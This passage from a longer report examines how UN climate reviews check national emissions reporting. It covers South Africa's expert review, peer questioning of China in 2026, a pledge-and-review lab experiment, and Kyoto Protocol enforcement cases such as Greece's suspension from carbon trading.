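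The team also found gaps in coverage. It recommended that South Africa add ostriches to its livestock emissions or mark them as "not estimated", and that it estimate emissions from its overseas territories or justify leaving them out. The government had treated the territories as insignificant because they make up 0.027 per cent of its area, but the rules allow a Party to do this only for sources and gases.

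Energy produced 78.6 per cent of South Africa's emissions in 2022, not counting land use, yet only one of the 35 findings is about energy in the inventory. That finding may be the most important. Between 2000 and 2020, South Africa's top-down estimate of carbon dioxide from fuel was on average 19 per cent higher than its sector-by-sector count, a gap of tens of millions of tonnes a year. South Africa had not clearly explained the gap. Emissions could be missing from the sector-by-sector count, or the top-down estimate could be wrong.

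The team responded to the discrepancy between the two results with an encouragement, because the rule about comparing them uses the word "should". It issued a recommendation on South Africa's mistake about how completely sugar cane burns. The type of finding depends on the verb in the rule, so a reader who counts only recommendations would miss the discrepancy, which could matter more than all the agricultural findings combined.

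### A target that leaves room for higher emissions

The review team also has to consider whether the Party is making progress on its NDC. South Africa set a range for each target year and tracks a single indicator, its net emissions excluding those from natural disturbances such as wildfires.

| Year | Million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|
| 2022 (reported emissions) | 394.3 |
| 2025 (target range) | 398 to 510 |
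| 2030 (target range) | 350 to 420 |

South Africa's emissions in 2022 were already below its target range for 2025, and could have risen by 29 per cent in three years without exceeding it. The reviewers concluded that South Africa was making progress towards its target by implementing climate policies. They also noted that slower economic growth had reduced industrial activity and energy use, but did not estimate how much of the fall in emissions was due to policy.

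Their report has errors of its own. It puts the 2022 emissions 29.3 per cent below the top of the 2025 range, but the correct figure is 22.7 per cent (115.7 out of 510). The body of the report bases the verdict on a comparison with projected emissions in 2030, which the guidelines forbid, while the conclusion bases it on the target ranges. A table of policies lists South Africa's main renewable energy programme as saving 14,310 tonnes in 2022, a figure so low that the table is probably in the wrong unit. These mistakes do not overturn the verdict, but they remained even though the government could comment on a draft and the secretariat edited the final text.

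The reviewers were not allowed to comment on how much room the 2025 target left, because paragraph 149 of the guidelines bars them from judging the adequacy of a Party's target or of the indicators it has chosen.

The ban follows from the framework's non-intrusive, non-punitive character, but it also has practical justifications. Whether South Africa's target is adequate depends on how much of the world's remaining emissions a country with its history and poverty may fairly claim, and an expert on manure or landfills has no special authority on that question. Reviewers would also probably learn less without the ban. South African officials admitted that data were missing and handed over their spreadsheets. They would have had good reason to be more guarded if their answers could be used to accuse the country of doing too little.

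One objection is that no body in the climate system, including the expert teams, assesses individual targets. An international team's finding of "making progress" may also sound like approval to people who don't know what the team was forbidden to consider.

The ban on reviewing indicators is harder to defend than the ban on reviewing targets. Suppose a government promises to cut emissions from transport and chooses the number of electric buses as its indicator. That number could rise every year while growing emissions from lorries outweighed any savings from the buses. The experts could judge whether the indicator measures what the government promised, since that is a technical question and doesn't require a view on how ambitious the promise should have been. Publishing the figures partly makes up for the ban on reviewing targets, because anyone can compare 394.3 with 510.

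### When the Party assesses itself

Judging progress sometimes raises questions close to the prohibited ones. Many developing countries have a conditional target, which they promise to meet only if they receive enough money, technology or other help. To say whether such a country is on track, reviewers need to know whether it received the help, but ruling on that would mean judging whether richer countries had given enough.

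In May 2026 the lead reviewers decided to leave this question to the Party. If the Party reports that its conditions were fully met, the team assesses the conditional target like any other. If it reports that they were only partly met or not met at all, the team records that progress still depends on the conditions and doesn't assess the target unless the Party asks. If the Party doesn't explain what its conditions were or whether they were met, the team asks it to, and recommends that it include the answer in its next report.

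This keeps the experts out of the argument over climate finance. It also lets a government that is falling behind on a conditional target avoid an assessment by stating that the help was insufficient. The review team will not test that statement, though it may well be true.

The lead reviewers had shown similar deference in September 2025. The guidelines require Parties to focus on the policies with the most significant effect on emissions, and the lead reviewers said that teams should accept a Party's statement that its list does so unless clear evidence contradicts it. They were stricter about Parties with several targets, asking teams to report on each indicator separately so that success on one would not hide failure on another.

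The lead reviewers could not agree on two other questions in May 2026. According to the UNFCCC meeting papers, the first was about *key and supporting indicators*. For example, a country might use total emissions as its key indicator and the share of renewable electricity as a supporting one, and the two might move in opposite directions. The second was about reports that contain targets from two successive NDCs, which will become more common now that many governments have a plan for 2035 alongside the one for 2030. They asked the secretariat to collect examples from the reviews for their next meeting.

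In 2025, the lead reviewers could not agree on how to treat a target's baseline after a Party recalculates its inventory. In 2026, they advised review teams to ask the Party how its current methods relate to those behind its nationally determined contribution, and to explain any inconsistency. Until the lead reviewers agree on more, two teams could look at similar figures and describe the progress differently.

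### Enough reviewers for every report

Andorra was the first country reviewed, in May 2024, according to the secretariat's list in UNFCCC's *Technical Experts Reviews of Biennial Transparency Reports under the Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2026). Guyana and Panama followed that year. By 30 September 2025, UNFCCC had completed 40 reviews and had ten in progress, but had published only 11 of the resulting reports. EnviroNews Nigeria reported that the total had reached 50 by the end of 2025 and that the secretariat had scheduled more than 30 others for the first half of 2026.

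The secretariat would have needed to complete 67 reviews a year to cover all 134 first-round reports in the two years before the next round. It completed 47 in 2025, and the schedule for early 2026 implies a rate of just over 60 a year. The guidelines let the secretariat spread its reviews over the period between one report and the next. If the early 2026 schedule held, about 50 first reports still had no review in the middle of that year. With teams the size of South Africa's, 67 separate reviews a year would need about 470 places for experts, or fewer if one team reviewed several countries.

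The time taken to publish the results varies widely. Reviewers visited Copenhagen and Dublin in the same week in spring 2025. The UNFCCC published its report on Denmark that October, less than six months later, but published its report on Ireland in June 2026, 13 months after the visit and past the time limit. Long delays are not inevitable, since the UNFCCC's report on Portugal took just over three months in 2026.

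Delays in review matter because the findings are supposed to improve the next report. Ireland had almost seven months between the publication of its review and the 31 December 2026 deadline for its second report, and it will have known the draft findings since the review week. A Party whose first review takes place in late 2026 or 2027 can't use the results in its second report, so the two-year cycle becomes, in effect, a four-year one.

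The secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depend on supplementary contributions from governments, and the lead reviewers asked developed countries in particular to keep contributing. They also urged governments to release experts from their ordinary jobs for the entire review, including the preparation and the writing. Many of these experts compile inventories for their own countries, so the second-round deadline puts pressure on them when the secretariat needs them for the first-round reviews. The lead reviewers suggested that experts take examinations in more than one subject, which would let the secretariat assemble teams from fewer people.

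*Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) anticipated difficulties and called for changes more than five years before the first reports were due. The secretariat has since found some ways to reduce the work. For example, the 27 member states of the European Union share one target, so a team considers progress on it once, in the review of the Union's own report. Teams reviewing the member states' reports check only that their tables match the Union's or refer to them.

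### The committee behind the reviews

A review team can't make a Party act on its recommendations, and it can't review a report that a Party hasn't submitted. The Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee, the expert body under Article 15, deals with both problems. Under its rules, parts of which appear in Gender Climate Tracker's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*, the Parties elect 12 members: two from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from a small island state and one from a least developed country. Members serve as individuals and try to decide by consensus. If that fails, three-quarters of the members present and voting can adopt a decision.

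The committee can open a case about a missing report without anyone's permission. Before a meeting, the secretariat provides an up-to-date list of NDCs and mandatory reports (UNFCCC, 2025). The committee can then hold a dialogue with the Party, put it in touch with sources of funding, or recommend that it draw up an action plan. The committee's strongest measure is a *finding of fact*, a formal statement that the Party has not met its obligation. It cannot impose sanctions like those countries could face under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

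The committee has yet to decide whether to name the twelve Parties that did not answer its letters. The public can already learn most of what naming them would reveal from the UNFCCC's list of submissions, but an official statement that a government has broken a rule is more awkward for that government than a gap in a list.

The committee has less power over poor reports than over missing ones. It may take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a Party's information and the guidelines, but only if the Party consents. It must also base its work on the recommendations in the final review reports, not the encouragements, so the unexplained 19 per cent gap in South Africa's fuel emissions could not by itself lead to a case, however long it lasted.

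No one has yet settled what counts as a "significant and persistent" inconsistency. In February and March 2026, members of the committee analysed the first 24 review reports to explore ways of identifying such inconsistencies, according to a presentation by UNFCCC (2026). At their meeting in late March, they discussed the results and saw a draft tool for analysing future reports. With only one round of reviews to go on, the committee can hardly show that any problem has persisted, but the second round will give it something to compare. South Africa's reliance on a 2016 survey of refrigerants, for example, would look persistent if it appeared again, but members would still have to decide whether the missing emissions were large enough to be significant.

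In May the lead reviewers called their role in developing these criteria critical and asked for more contact with the committee. More contact could make repeated recommendations harder to ignore. It could also change the reviews, since a government that expects the committee to read a recommendation has more reason to dispute it at the draft stage.

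## How governments question each other, and whether it changes what they do

After the experts publish their review, the Party takes part in the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. Other governments may ask about two subjects: how the Party is implementing and achieving its NDC, and what it is doing about climate finance under Article 9 of the Paris Agreement.

Governments fought over this kind of questioning for years. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the United States insisted that developing countries, especially China, open their climate policies to international scrutiny. China and India objected to outsiders verifying measures they had taken voluntarily. *Performing accountability* (Gupta et al., 2021) describes the compromise that followed. Developed countries went through a "multilateral assessment", while developing countries went through a milder "facilitative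 sharing of views", in which other governments could not ask whether a country's policies were appropriate. The Paris Agreement replaced both with a single process for all countries, with a mandate that closely resembles that of the milder process.

### Written questions, then five minutes at the microphone

The timetable is worked out backwards from the date of the public session. UNFCCC's *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP3)* (2026) gives these limits and dates for the June 2026 session.

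| Step | Time limit | June 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Other Parties send written questions | Between three and two months before the session | 8 March to 8 April |
| The Party answers in writing | One month before, or two weeks for a developing country that needs more time | 8 May or 25 May |
| The Party makes a statement and answers questions in public | During the session | 10, 12 and 13 June |

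A Party "shall" make its best efforts to answer on time, but can choose whether to answer a question that arrives late. It also judges for itself whether a written question is in scope. If it considers a question out of scope, it can say so in its answer, according to Gardiner (2026), in *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement*. Julia Gardiner chairs the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, the UNFCCC body that holds the sessions.

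Parties appear in the public session in groups of four or five, with about 90 minutes per group. Each Party gives a statement of up to five minutes, and then the group takes questions. Observers can attend and anyone can watch a recording, but only governments may ask questions. Gardiner advises governments to send detailed technical questions in writing and use the session for policy questions. A Party that runs out of time can send further answers within 30 days.

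### Who asked and who stayed silent

According to the UNFCCC, three Parties went through the first session, in 2025, and nine went through the second that November, when 46 Parties took part in total. Thirty-seven Parties went through the June 2026 session in Bonn, including China, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Together, the 37 account for about half of the world's emissions.

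The UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026) records 182 written questions, all from seven high-income Parties: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Bhutan, Latvia, Lithuania and Uruguay received none, and the other 33 received an average of five or six each.

More governments asked questions in person than in writing. The 24 Parties that spoke asked 148 questions. The European Union and seven of its member states made up a third of the 24. Nine were developing countries that had submitted no written questions: Belize, the Cook Islands, Gambia, Malawi, Malaysia, the Philippines, Samoa, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. For a small delegation, asking a question aloud is much easier than reading dozens of technical reports in English and drafting questions two months ahead.

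That doesn't explain why the large emerging economies (China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Russia) asked nothing in either phase. Gupta and colleagues found that in the 2016 and 2017 sessions for developing countries, China asked more questions than any other developing country, followed by India and Brazil. The United States, which has since left the Agreement, was also among the most active questioners then. Only ten of the 37 Parties that presented in June 2026 asked other Parties questions in their own name, although the European Union could speak for its members.

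The schedule gave the 37 Parties only twelve hours, or about 19 minutes each for the statement, questions and answers, compared with about 35 minutes for each country in the earlier sessions. In June, 42 of the 148 oral questions, addressed to 22 Parties, went unanswered in the room, and the chair invited those Parties to reply in writing.

The fourth session took place at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. According to a draft of the summit's main political decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), 80 Parties had gone through the process by 19 November, up from 49 after June. About 31 Parties must therefore have taken part in Antalya, fewer than the 40 or so that the UN had expected. The draft also lists 140 first reports and 112 expert reviews, so 60 Parties had yet to face questions on their first report six weeks before the second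 was due. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments never adopted the draft, because negotiations collapsed in a dispute over whether it should mention a transition away from fossil fuels.

### Nineteen written questions to China

China received 19 of the 182 written questions, more than three times the average. Canada sent six, South Korea and the European Union four each, Japan two, and three other governments one each. UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – China* (2026) contains answers to all 19, and China did not call any of the questions out of scope.

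Japan asked China whether it would raise its target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, pointing out that China had passed that level by the end of 2024. China answered that its capacity had reached 1,840 gigawatts by the end of 2025, 53 per cent above the target, and that it did not plan to change the 2030 figure. It referred Japan to its newer target of 3,600 gigawatts by 2035.

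Expert reviewers could not have asked this question, because it concerns how ambitious a target is. China could have declined to answer, but it clearly said no. The exchange did not change the target, but it put on record that China was keeping a target it had already exceeded by half.

New Zealand and the European Union asked about the emissions projections missing from China's first report, which had mentioned plans to develop models over the medium to long term. China told New Zealand that it had not made enough progress to include projections in its second report either, and that it was seeking money and technical help. This was new information for anyone waiting for the second report.

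Neither government asked why China could not produce a projection. When Canada asked about China's climate finance needs, China replied that it had based its estimate on research by Tsinghua University, a state climate research centre and an investment bank, among others. China could presumably get emissions scenarios from such institutions too, but the written record contains no follow-up on this point.

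Canada also asked how China had changed its calculation of carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, on which China's climate target depends. China explained that its report had counted carbon dioxide from energy, and that the new method also counts emissions from certain industrial uses of fossil fuels, such as making ammonia and methanol. This is probably the most valuable technical answer of the 19, because without it readers could compare figures that measure different things. But China did not give the ratio under both methods or say whether it would recalculate earlier years, so readers cannot yet tell how much of any future improvement will come from the new definition.

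Other answers added less. Japan and the European Union both asked why the inventory ended three years before the report instead of two, and China gave them identical three-paragraph answers. South Korea noted that non-fossil sources supplied 17.9 per cent of China's energy in 2023, against a target of about 25 per cent for 2030, and asked which policies would close the gap. China replied with a more recent figure, 21.7 per cent for 2025, and a list of achievements and plans. The new figure is helpful because it shows that China has only about 3.3 percentage points to gain in five years, but readers could also have found it in the official Chinese statistics that China cited.

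Canada came closest to testing whether China's emissions figures are accurate when it asked how China uses atmospheric measurements in preparing its inventory. China replied that its team had compared the inventory with published estimates based on such measurements and found that the estimates varied too much from year to year to be reliable. China didn't publish the numbers from this comparison, so outsiders can't judge whether the discrepancy came from the atmospheric estimates or the inventory.

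None of the 19 written questions mentioned coal, although coal supplied more than half of China's energy. In the public session, Canada asked about coal's remaining role and the lessons of moving away from it. In its written reply after the session, China (2026) said that coal's share of energy consumption had fallen from 72.4 per cent to 53.2 per cent in the two decades to 2024, and attributed the fall to a policy of building new energy sources before closing old ones. A country's coal use can grow while coal's share falls, if total energy use grows faster. The reply gave no tonnage and no date by which coal use would decline.

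China's answers gave several facts that were not in the passages the questions quoted from its report, mostly where the questioner had identified a specific gap. Broad questions about policy got general answers. This kind of questioning can reveal that a report is incomplete, and sometimes that it is inconsistent. It can't do much about a false report unless the questioner has its own evidence, and it can't be used on a Party that hasn't filed a report.

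### An experiment with poker chips and school grades

The June record can't show whether questioning leads governments to cut emissions, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, addressed this problem by running the same laboratory game with and without a review.

In the experiment, 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, so a group had 100 chips. Every chip a player gave up paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group gave up 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Above 50, the probability of this loss fell linearly to zero at 100. The instructions did not mention climate change.

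Suppose a group has already given more than 50 chips and a player is considering giving one more red chip, which would cost that player €1. Each of the five players would gain €0.05, and their risk of losing €20 would fall by two percentage points, which is worth €0.40 on average. The player giving the chip would get back €0.45 of the €1, while the group would gain €2.25 in total. Governments have a similar problem with expensive emission cuts, since each pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else.

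The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed chips in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see everyone else's choices. In three versions of the game, the players also graded each other on the scale used in German schools, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The group could see each player's average grade, but the grades had no effect on the money.

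| When the players graded each other | Average grade | Lowest and highest group contribution (chips out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 35 and 78 |
| After the pledges | 2.1 | 54 and 85 |
| Between the two rounds of contributions | 3.3 | 30 and 92 |
| After both rounds | 3.6 | 25 and 95 |

Review affected players' pledges more than their contributions. Pledges were higher in all three versions with grading, though the evidence was weak in some comparisons. When the grades came after the pledges or between the rounds, contributions did not differ significantly from those in the version without review. When players knew that they would be graded at the end, average contributions were 19 per cent higher, which cut the average probability of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent. If grading had no effect, a difference in contributions at least that large would still occur about one time in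 nine, so the result is suggestive at best.

The students were good at spotting broken promises. High pledges earned better grades when students graded right after the pledges, but when they graded at the end, players who had pledged a lot tended to receive worse grades for a given contribution, because many of them had fallen short. Barrett and Dannenberg found that review raised the group's target, which led to higher pledges, and that higher pledges made players expect more from each other and give somewhat more themselves. They found no direct effect of review on contributions.

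Each version of the experiment had only nine or ten groups, and contributions varied enormously within each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The game also differed from the climate process, putting more pressure on the students in some ways and less in others. The students received a public grade and could see exactly what everyone had given, whereas governments in Bonn get no grade and work from figures compiled by the Party under review. But the students would never play with the same group again, while a government will have to report again in two years and deals with the same countries on trade and security in the meantime. Voters, journalists and courts at home may also use what a government says abroad, and the game had no equivalent.

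Some laboratory results are more encouraging. Economists who tested a different pledge-and-review game found that it made groups more efficient in every version they tried. They suggested that people willing to cooperate if others do can use pledges to test their partners without risk. This supports exchanging pledges, but provides little evidence about whether questioning them afterwards helps.

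### Praise, and the risk of ritual

Gupta and colleagues studied the first four rounds of the facilitative sharing of views, held in 2016 and 2017, in which 35 developing countries presented their reports. At least one of the researchers attended each round. They transcribed the recordings and coded who asked whom about what. Thirty-four countries asked questions, twelve of them developing countries.

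The questioners asked most about emissions inventories and how countries had set up their systems for measuring and reporting, less about policies to cut emissions, and least about the support developing countries had received. They also spent much of the time congratulating each other, which the study calls "naming and praising". Gupta and colleagues warned that the exercise could become a ritual because governments had little time or capacity to take part, each question got one answer without a real dialogue, and nobody recommended any follow-up. They compared it to the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members question each other on human rights. Some scholars have made the same complaint about that process, but others think it strengthens human rights norms because governments renew their commitments in public.

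The study describes how governments behaved in the sessions but did not track their emissions or policies afterwards, so it can't show that the sessions failed to change anything. Governments also now seem to spend more of their time on what a country is doing about its emissions than the study found. About half of the oral questions in June 2026 concerned emission-cutting policies and NDCs, and about a fifth concerned the institutions and laws behind a country's reporting, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). The two sources sort questions differently, though, and the 2026 session included developed countries.

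Time has become even shorter, and praise is now close to official policy. In the July letter, Gardiner called the process an opportunity "to understand and commend countries' progress". Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, told the June session how many Australian households had rooftop solar panels and how many home batteries the country was installing each day.

### The case for learning and trust

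Supporters reply that critics judge the process by the wrong purpose. According to the UNFCCC, governments take part to share experience, learn from one another and build trust. The friendly tone may also make officials more candid, as it seemed to in South Africa's expert review. China, for example, acknowledged that it had no national statistics on climate projects that receive foreign support and no accounting method of its own for climate finance, and it asked for help with both.

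Cogswell (2026), in *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable*, argues that polite questions can still be probing. Cogswell, who works at the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, notes that in June governments asked Canada, Japan, Mexico, Sweden and the United Kingdom, among others, about their progress towards their 2030 targets and the policies that would get them there. Any government can therefore compare a country's target with what its current policies will deliver, a comparison that reviewers are not allowed to use to assess progress.

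The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES) also supports the process, but complains in *Turning Global Climate Commitments into Implementation* (2026) that governments have mostly used it for technical exchanges. Some countries that took part in November 2025 had invited difficult questions and felt they received none. C2ES wants governments to ask each other about their responsibilities for climate finance, the state of conditional targets, and gaps between targets and policies. It also proposed that the countries presiding over the climate summits send ministers or other senior figures to answer. Australia and Brazil did so in June, and the president of the 2025 summit gave Brazil's statement.

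The complaint from countries that wanted harder questions suggests that the questioners were more cautious than the rules or the Parties required. Governments may hold back because they will soon be answering questions themselves. If so, longer sessions alone would not make the questions tougher.

There is some evidence of learning. China said that while preparing its first report it had drawn on a method for tracking climate finance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and had benefited from discussions with Australia, the European Union and Germany. After finishing the report, it issued a formal work plan for producing the next ones. But this all happened before other governments questioned China in 2026, so it resulted from the duty to report and ordinary contacts between officials. The June meetings also included informal dialogues, with 14 rounds of five-minute conversations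 between delegates, which might lead to more such contacts.

There is less evidence about trust. The UNFCCC and Gupta and colleagues both consider greater trust a possible benefit, but neither measured whether governments trusted each other more after a session, or whether this led any of them to cut emissions further.

Each of the 49 Parties in the first three sessions went through the process only once, so nobody can yet check whether they acted on what their peers asked. The reports due on 31 December 2026 will allow a first comparison. In China's report, readers can look for a more recent inventory year, the data on stored carbon dioxide that the European Union asked about, and an explanation of how the new carbon intensity figures relate to the old ones.

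## What earlier climate reviews caught

The Paris reviews began too recently to show whether governments fix the problems that reviewers find. Two older review systems ran long enough to provide some evidence, and many countries went through both. Under the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, reviewers could replace a country's figures and refer the country to a committee that could suspend it from carbon trading. From 2014 to 2024, industrialised countries also filed *biennial reports*, which preceded today's biennial transparency reports. Experts reviewed these too, but countries faced no penalty for a bad report.

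### How Kyoto reviewers could change the numbers

Kyoto limited each country's total emissions for the five years from 2008 to 2012. This limit, the *assigned amount*, was a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by five. Greece's percentage was 125, because the members of the European Union had shared out a joint target and some of them had room to grow. Oinonen (2008), in *Introduction to the Initial Review Report of Greece*, gives the calculation for the base year that Greece reported:

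111.05 million tonnes × 1.25 × 5 = 694.1 million tonnes

Each tonne added to the base year therefore let Greece emit another 6.25 tonnes between 2008 and 2012. Governments gained by overreporting their base-year emissions, whereas reviewers usually worry about underreporting.

When a team suspected errors, it gave the country a list of them at the end of its visit. The country had six weeks to explain or revise its estimate. If the answer did not satisfy the experts, they calculated a replacement figure, called an *adjustment*, and notified the country. The country could accept or reject it, and silence counted as acceptance. Slovakia disputed its adjustments, and the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee took up the disagreement, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012).

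If a new number wasn't enough to fix a problem, the team could raise a *question of implementation*, a formal statement that a country had left a problem with a mandatory requirement unresolved. The question went to the Compliance Committee, which had a facilitative branch that gave advice and an enforcement branch that worked much like a court, with written submissions, hearings and published decisions. The enforcement branch could make a decision only with the support of both its members from industrialised countries and its other members. It could bar a country from the Protocol's carbon markets, where governments traded parts of their emissions limits and earned credits from projects abroad.

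### Six corrections to Greece's base year

Six experts visited Athens from 23 to 28 April 2007 and concluded that Greece had overestimated its base-year emissions from energy. Greece sent explanations but no new estimates, so the team calculated six adjustments. The adjustments took effect after Greece missed the deadline to accept or reject them, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007).

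| Source | What looked wrong | What the team used instead | Cut (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide from burning solid and liquid fuels | Greece had not explained its emission factors, and they departed from IPCC guidance | IPCC default factors | 2.0 |
| Domestic flights | Fuel use did not match flight statistics | Landings and take-offs | 0.88 |
| Lignite in power stations | The emission factor was higher than in the study Greece cited | The study's factor | 0.75 |
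| Wood and other biomass burned in homes | Greece reported the same quantity every year from 1990 to 2004 | UN food and agriculture statistics | 0.20 |
| Lubricants in road vehicles | Use per unit of fuel was nine times the average of three other countries | Those countries' average | 0.11 |
| Lignite for making ammonia | The quantity was too high | Greece's statistical yearbook | 0.09 |

Four of the six corrections relied on figures from outside the inventory. South Africa's reviewers used the same kind of evidence on fertiliser in 2025, but under the Paris rules they could only recommend that the government find better data.

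The lignite correction shows how an adjustment worked, and why a country would want to avoid one. Greece's main power company had found that its lignite (a soft brown coal) released 122 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. The inventory compilers converted this figure to carbon, rounded it up to 34 tonnes and converted it back, which gave 122.173. Multiplied by all the lignite that the power stations burned, the rounding made a visible difference:

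- Greece's figure: 288,585 terajoules × 122.173 = 35.257 million tonnes
- With the study's factor: 288,585 terajoules × 122 = 35.207 million tonnes
- After the margin of caution: 35.207 million tonnes × 0.98 = 34.503 million tonnes

The rounding had added only about 50,000 tonnes, but the adjustment removed 754,000. The difference came from the factor of 0.98, which the rules required so that any remaining error would count against the country. Greece could have avoided more than nine-tenths of this cut by filing the corrected estimate itself, as the reviewers had asked.

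Together the adjustments reduced Greece's base-year emissions by 3.7 per cent and its five-year limit by 25.4 million tonnes. Its average annual allowance fell from 138.8 to 133.7 million tonnes. Greece had reported emissions of 137.6 million tonnes for 2004, which was just below the old annual average but above the new one. That comparison is slightly unfair to Greece, because correcting the same methods in later years would probably have lowered the 2004 figure as well.

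The team also found that Greece had underestimated some of its base-year emissions, including methane from landfills and several refrigerant gases. It made no adjustments for these, because the underestimates had only made Greece's limit tighter.

### A contract runs out in Athens

Greece lost its right to trade for a different reason. The National Observatory of Athens had compiled the inventory under contract to the environment ministry. On the first day of the visit, Greek officials mentioned that this contract had ended and that nobody had decided what would happen next. In *National System Greece* (2008), Paul Filliger describes the exchange that followed. He was the Swiss expert on the team who reviewed Greece's *national system*, meaning the institutions, staff and procedures behind its inventory.

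On 24 April the team asked how Greece would keep the work going, how the observatory would pass on its knowledge, and whether the experts could meet the people now in charge. Four days later, officials answered that a division of the ministry had taken over. They did not describe the staff or their skills, and the meeting never took place. In June they sent an organisation chart. In November they wrote that the visit had coincided with a transition, and proposed that the next annual review look into the matter. Greece submitted the inventory due on 15 April 2007 about seven months late, on 23 November.

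Filliger had concluded during the visit that the existing inventory followed the rules, apart from the errors the team later adjusted. Oinonen, one of the team's two lead reviewers, called the observatory's staff open and professional. The experts worried that Greece might not be able to produce another inventory of the same quality without that staff, and they raised this as a question of implementation in their review report of 28 December 2007.

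The first detailed answer arrived on 26 February 2008, a week before the enforcement branch's hearing in Bonn. The National Technical University of Athens would now compile the inventory. Filliger thought the description was very good, but he could not judge the new team until it had produced something.

The branch agreed with him. It found Greece in non-compliance on 6 March and confirmed the finding on 17 April by eight votes to one, as UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2008) records. Greece had to submit a repair plan within three months and could not trade until it had resolved the problem. The branch also wanted experts to visit again and review an inventory by the new team, and said that filing an inventory on time would not be enough. Greece had objected that nobody could arrange such a visit before the final decision was due. The objection was reasonable, because nothing Greece wrote in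 those weeks could have supplied the evidence the branch wanted.

Greece sent a plan to fix the problems in July, and in October the branch asked for a better one. Experts returned to Greece, and their report of 17 October confirmed that the new team had received the observatory's data and could do the work. The university had a five-year contract and would train ministry staff. The ministry had named substitutes in case people left and would keep its own archive. The reviewers also considered the 2008 inventory much better than earlier ones. On 13 November the branch restored Greece's right to trade, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008). The suspension had lasted almost seven months.

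The timing suggests that the threat of suspension helped. Greece took ten months to answer the experts' questions properly, and did so within two months of the referral to the branch. However, it hired the university at about the same time, so it may just have had more to report by then.

### Five more suspensions

UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* lists twelve enforcement cases, involving eleven countries. These are the other five that the branch had suspended by the end of 2011:

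| Country | Fault | Suspended | Trading restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Added 3.5 million tonnes to its base year | November 2009 | 2012 |
| Bulgaria | National system did not meet the rules | 2010 | After a revised repair plan in October 2010 |
| Romania | National system did not fully work as required | August 2011 | July 2012 |
| Ukraine | National system and reporting did not meet the rules | October 2011 | March 2012 |
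| Lithuania | National system did not meet the rules | December 2011 | October 2012 |

IISD (2011), a research institute on sustainable development, reported that the experts had found a substantial number of smaller sources still marked "not estimated" in Romania's inventory. Romania's suspension lasted about ten and a half months, based on the dates in the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol*. Ukraine's lasted only five, according to the same database. Bulgaria, like Greece before it, had to write its repair plan twice before it regained its rights (IISD reported both versions).

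These four countries had a strong reason to cooperate, because a suspended country could not sell its surplus emissions allowances. They had large surpluses because their heavy industry had shrunk after the end of communism, leaving their emissions far below 1990 levels.

Croatia's case was a legal dispute over whether an earlier permission applied to the Kyoto Protocol. In 2006 the members of the climate convention had allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions. Croatia used the same addition to calculate its Kyoto limit, which was 95 per cent of base-year emissions. This would have raised the limit by 16.6 million tonnes over five years (3.5 × 0.95 × 5). The reviewers said the permission did not apply to the Protocol. According to a UNFCCC document, Croatia protested that five other countries, including Bulgaria and Romania, had received similar flexibility under Kyoto.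 It also appealed to the Protocol's members, according to UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010).

Croatia eventually withdrew its disagreement with the experts and asked for its trading rights back, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*. The review uncovered nothing, because Croatia had never hidden the 3.5 million tonnes. But the suspension of those rights gave Croatia a reason to accept a ruling it thought unfair.

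### What enforcement did not stop

Canada also faced a case in 2008 because it had not finished the electronic registry that countries needed to hold and trade their allowances (UNFCCC, *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties*, 2008). By June the registry was working, and the enforcement branch dropped the case.

Canada's emissions were a much larger problem, because they had risen despite its promise to cut them to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave the Protocol, and it left a year later, before the committee could apply this penalty. The facilitative branch exchanged letters with Canada around that time, according to UNFCCC (2012), but it could only offer advice. The United States had never ratified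 the Protocol.

Enforcement therefore worked on countries that wanted to stay in the system and use its markets. Canada fixed its registry, which was cheap, but left when staying would have required an expensive cut in emissions or a large purchase of allowances.

Ukraine came before the enforcement branch again in 2016 for failing to produce the final report on whether it had kept within its limit. The branch declared the case resolved in September 2017, a year after it began, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol II*.

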